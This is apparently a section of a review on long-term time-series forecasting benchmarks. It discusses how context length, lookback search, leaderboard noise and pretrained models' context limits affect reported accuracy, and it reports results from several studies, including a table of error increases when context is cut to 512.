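After tuning, the version of PatchTST that treats each series separately had the best average rank on seven standard data sets, 2.14 out of 10. That lead is less certain because Abdelmalak and colleagues took PatchTST's results on two of the data sets from an earlier paper. On one of these, road traffic, PatchTST and a version of TimeMixer have identical errors at all four horizons, which suggests a copying mistake. On six simulated physical and biological systems whose variables strongly affect one another, PatchTST's average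 rank was 5.17.

Other studies disagree about how much a longer context helps. In *TA-SparseMG* (2026), increasing the context from 96 to 720 with all other settings unchanged reduced one model's average mean squared error on six data sets by 19%, from 0.354 to 0.287. In *Beyond Model Ranking* (2025), the error on a 15-minute data set was 0.371 with a context of 336, rose to 0.384 with 720, then fell to 0.366 with 1,024 and 0.360 with 2,048. *RI-Loss* (2025) warns that old values can make forecasts worse if the distribution of the data has changed.

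Default context lengths also differ between models. According to *Enhancing Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Global Temporal Retrieval* (2026), the default is 336 for DLinear and PatchTST but 720 for two newer models, RAFT and SparseTSF. Comparing models at their defaults tests each one together with its context length. This is useful for someone choosing a forecasting tool, but it doesn't show which architecture would do best with the same history.

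*LETS Forecast* (2025) describes an increasingly common protocol, *lookback search*, which uses the best of four context lengths for each model. This is fair if researchers choose the length on validation data, but if they choose it by test error, the reported error is too low because it is the lowest of four test results. Even a small bias could matter, because the differences between leading models are often small.

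### Does any architecture lead consistently?

Tuning the context length doesn't produce a clear winner. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compared DLinear and four transformers or related networks on 14 data sets. They ran 40 trials for each search, with contexts from 96 to 512, and trained more than 3,500 networks in all. The models' average ranks by mean squared error ranged from 2.93 to 3.21 out of 5, close to the 3 that each would average if all were equally good.

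Small changes to the benchmark were enough to make one model look best. Across all the data sets, iTransformer had an average mean squared error of 0.57, compared with 0.71 to 0.80 for three of its competitors. Nearly all of this lead came from one data set of brain signals, without which the four models' averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.51. On a subset of six data sets, leaving out each of the four horizons in turn gave three different winners. The published version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2026), extends the study to eight models and about 5,000 networks and also finds that slight changes in the set-up can overturn claims of progress.

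Benchmarks of pretrained models have a similar problem. In *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, Sikder and Pillutla (2026) calculated that, in September 2026, two models on the GIFT-Eval benchmark had to be about 6.8 places apart in average rank to be reliably distinguished. The typical gap between neighbours in the top ten was 0.91. After correcting for multiple comparisons, Sikder and Pillutla could not distinguish any model in the top ten from the one directly below it.

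Some architectures still suit a given series better than others. In the experiments by Abdelmalak and colleagues, models that used related series won 18 of 24 comparisons on the simulated systems but only 7 of 28 on the standard data sets. An analyst can therefore learn more from tests on data similar to their own than from an overall ranking.

### Pretrained models and their context limits

A pretrained model doesn't need training windows from the user's series, so a longer context doesn't reduce the training data. But developers pretrain each model with a maximum context, and users may not benefit from exceeding it. For example, *FlexCast* (2026) includes a comparison in which the Sundial model received 2,880 values, its supported maximum, while two others received 3,072.

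Short contexts can make time-series foundation models much less accurate. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) reports high errors in forecasting building occupancy with 48 hours of context or less. Accuracy improved as the context grew to 480 steps, or five working days, which was close to the 512-step limit from pretraining. Longer contexts also take more computation. In a standard transformer, doubling the context roughly quadruples the computation needed to compare every part of it with every other.

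*Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (2026) illustrates the benefit of higher context limits by comparing forecasts from models with contexts of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. The models with shorter contexts sometimes missed a repeating pattern. These are selected examples, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

Sikder and Pillutla measured the effect more systematically by running four pretrained models on 70 combinations of data set, sampling frequency and horizon from GIFT-Eval. Each model forecast once with the context length set in the benchmark's reference code and once with only the latest 512 values. The targets and model weights were the same both times, so the change in error comes from the history the models received.

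| Model | Usual maximum context | Increase in error with 512 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 | 15,360 | 15.3% | 4.1% to 32.6% |
| Toto | 4,096 | 15.3% | 4.0% to 27.1% |
| Moirai-2.0 | 4,000 | 6.2% | 1.6% to 10.4% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 2,048 | 2.7% | −0.9% to 6.2% |

For comparison, the errors of the models in GIFT-Eval's top ten differed by at most 11.8% on the same tasks. A different context length could therefore affect the error as much as the choice between leading models, although the intervals are too wide to be sure. Two newer models, TimesFM-3 and Timestral, had error increases of 31.8% and 28.9%, but on only 12 of the tasks. The direction of the effect is well established for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, whose errors rose on 64 of the 70 tasks. Its size is less certain, since leaving out one group of related data sets reduced the estimate for TimesFM-2.5 to 6.7%.

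A longer context can improve reported accuracy, though it doesn't always. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026) tested six pretrained models with different context lengths and a fixed horizon. On Polish electricity data, increasing the context from 120 to 624 hours reduced the average percentage error of Chronos-2 from 6.7% to 4.4%. It also made the model's uncertainty estimates more reliable. An 80% prediction interval should miss 20% of outcomes, and the gap between the actual miss rate and that target fell from 17 percentage points to 4.

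On vehicle counts recorded every second at a road junction, TimesFM's error fell from 36% with a context of 180 seconds to 21% with 1,260, then rose slightly to 22.5% with 2,460. The error of PatchTST, which Michael and colleagues trained on the data, rose from 31.5% to 52%. They attribute this to overfitting as the number of inputs grew.

The traffic results also show why the targets need to stay fixed as context length changes. Michael and colleagues scored all the models on the same values at each context length, but a longer context moved the first target later. Their procedure gives 121 test windows with the shortest context and only 83 with the longest, which leaves out the first 41 minutes of a two-hour recording. TimesFM's small loss of accuracy at the longest context could therefore come from the change in targets. The electricity series is much longer and lost only 4% of its windows,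 so the improvement there is more convincing.

The running average in the same study shows most clearly how old values can increase forecast error. This simple method predicts that future values will equal the mean of the context. On a US share index fund that rose over the long term, the method's five-day error grew from 2.5% with a context of 25 days to 14.8% with 509, because the average included more old, low prices. Over the same range, the error of TiRex, a pretrained model, fell slightly from 1.40% to 1.26%.

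A model may have received less context than the paper reports. Sikder and Pillutla checked 48 runs and found that 13 had less history available than the documented length. On a series of US births, models with documented contexts of 2,048, 4,000 and 15,360 all received 983 values. The benchmark's reference code passes 4,000 values to the released Moirai-2.0 model, even though the model's documented maximum is 512, and the forecasts change when it receives only 512. Sikder and Pillutla therefore recommend reporting the median and minimum number of past values the model received, along with the number of test windows and the stride between them.
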